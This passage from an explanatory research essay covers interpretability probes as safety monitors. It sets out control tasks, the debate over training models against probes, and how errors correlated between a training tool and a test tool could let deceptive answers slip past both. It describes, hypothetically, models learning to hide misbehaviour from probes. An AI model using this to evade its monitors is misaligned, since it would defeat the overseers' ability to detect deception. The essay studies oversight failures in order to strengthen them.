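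*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it one fixed label, so the best possible model for the control only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper reports that it makes tuning probes for selectivity unnecessary.

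A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

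Developers could test a fresh harmfulness probe in a similar way by training a control probe with the labels shuffled among texts on the same topic. If the real probe did no better than the control, it would probably be recognising dangerous topics rather than harmful answers.

### Should some tools stay out of training?

All these tests depend on a measurement that training has not corrupted. Some critics, including Mowshowitz, therefore want developers to reserve interpretability for testing. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies his argument to Goodfire's plans.

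One commenter on Neel Nanda's February 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argued that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it may still be there but hidden at the deepest level they can inspect. The commenter also feared that companies would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it hides misbehaviour, when the burden of proof should be on those who want to use it.

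Nanda replied that "Interpretability is not a single technique that breaks or not." If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones might still work, and so might probes for other concepts or activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret another model's activations. He also doubts that interpretability is a dependable test yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He thinks rejecting a method requires showing not only that training defeats a tool, but also that the method fails at its purpose or that the lost tool was important.

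Nanda answers the claim that training on one probe must ruin every other check, but he doesn't show that the tools that still work would be good enough. He acknowledges this and says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would also defeat activation oracles.

Another commenter suspected that using a probe as a reward would be worse than passing gradients through it, because the model might learn to evade probes in general. The short harmfulness runs by Fel and colleagues are evidence against this, because the original probe kept its AUC when it was used only as a reward. Much longer runs could turn out differently.

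Goodfire's Tom McGrath proposes using one set of tools to train a model and a different set to test it. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and he suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A thorough test before deployment can use far more compute. For that he would reserve activation oracles, a related method called LatentQA, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. He describes the proposal as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

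### What would make two tools independent

Two tools are independent only if they make different mistakes, and different names or designs don't guarantee that. Mallen and colleagues similarly note that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, as long as its errors are not correlated with those sources' errors.

Suppose that tool A helps with training, tool B is kept for testing, and each misses 10% of deceptive answers. If their misses are independent, B also misses 10% of the answers that A misses. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is

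0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

so B misses 55% of the answers that A misses. Training against A favours exactly those answers. If the model learned to give a random selection of them, B would miss more than half of its lies, despite having missed only 10% before training.

Tools can make the same mistakes because they use the same labels, fitting texts or layer, or because they make the same assumption about how a model stores information. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes used different examples from the training probes, but the same layer, the same linear form and labels from the same classifier. They could therefore show that the model had changed in a way that fooled one probe, but they could not detect a kind of toxicity that the classifier overlooked. McGrath notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far all assume a similar structure in a model's activations.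 He is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles, which could find information stored in other ways.

Training must also be unable to change the test tool's weights. Activation oracles and LatentQA use a separate decoder. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report information held in the model. This gives the persona direct access to the model's internal states, but further training could alter any weights it shares with the model. Even two separate decoders would both fail if training removed the relevant information from the activations, so outside measurements of behaviour are still necessary.

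Measuring the correlation before training is not enough, because training can push the model toward rare answers that both tools miss. A better experiment would train a model against A on a task whose true outcomes a program can check, then measure how often B detects the remaining failures.

B can also lose its independence through the developers' decisions. Suppose that every training run produces a deceptive model and B has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the developers discard every model that B flags and try again, the chance that a deceptive model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though B never supplied a reward or gradient. Testing once before deployment, as McGrath suggests, avoids this only if the developers do more than train another model when B raises an alarm.
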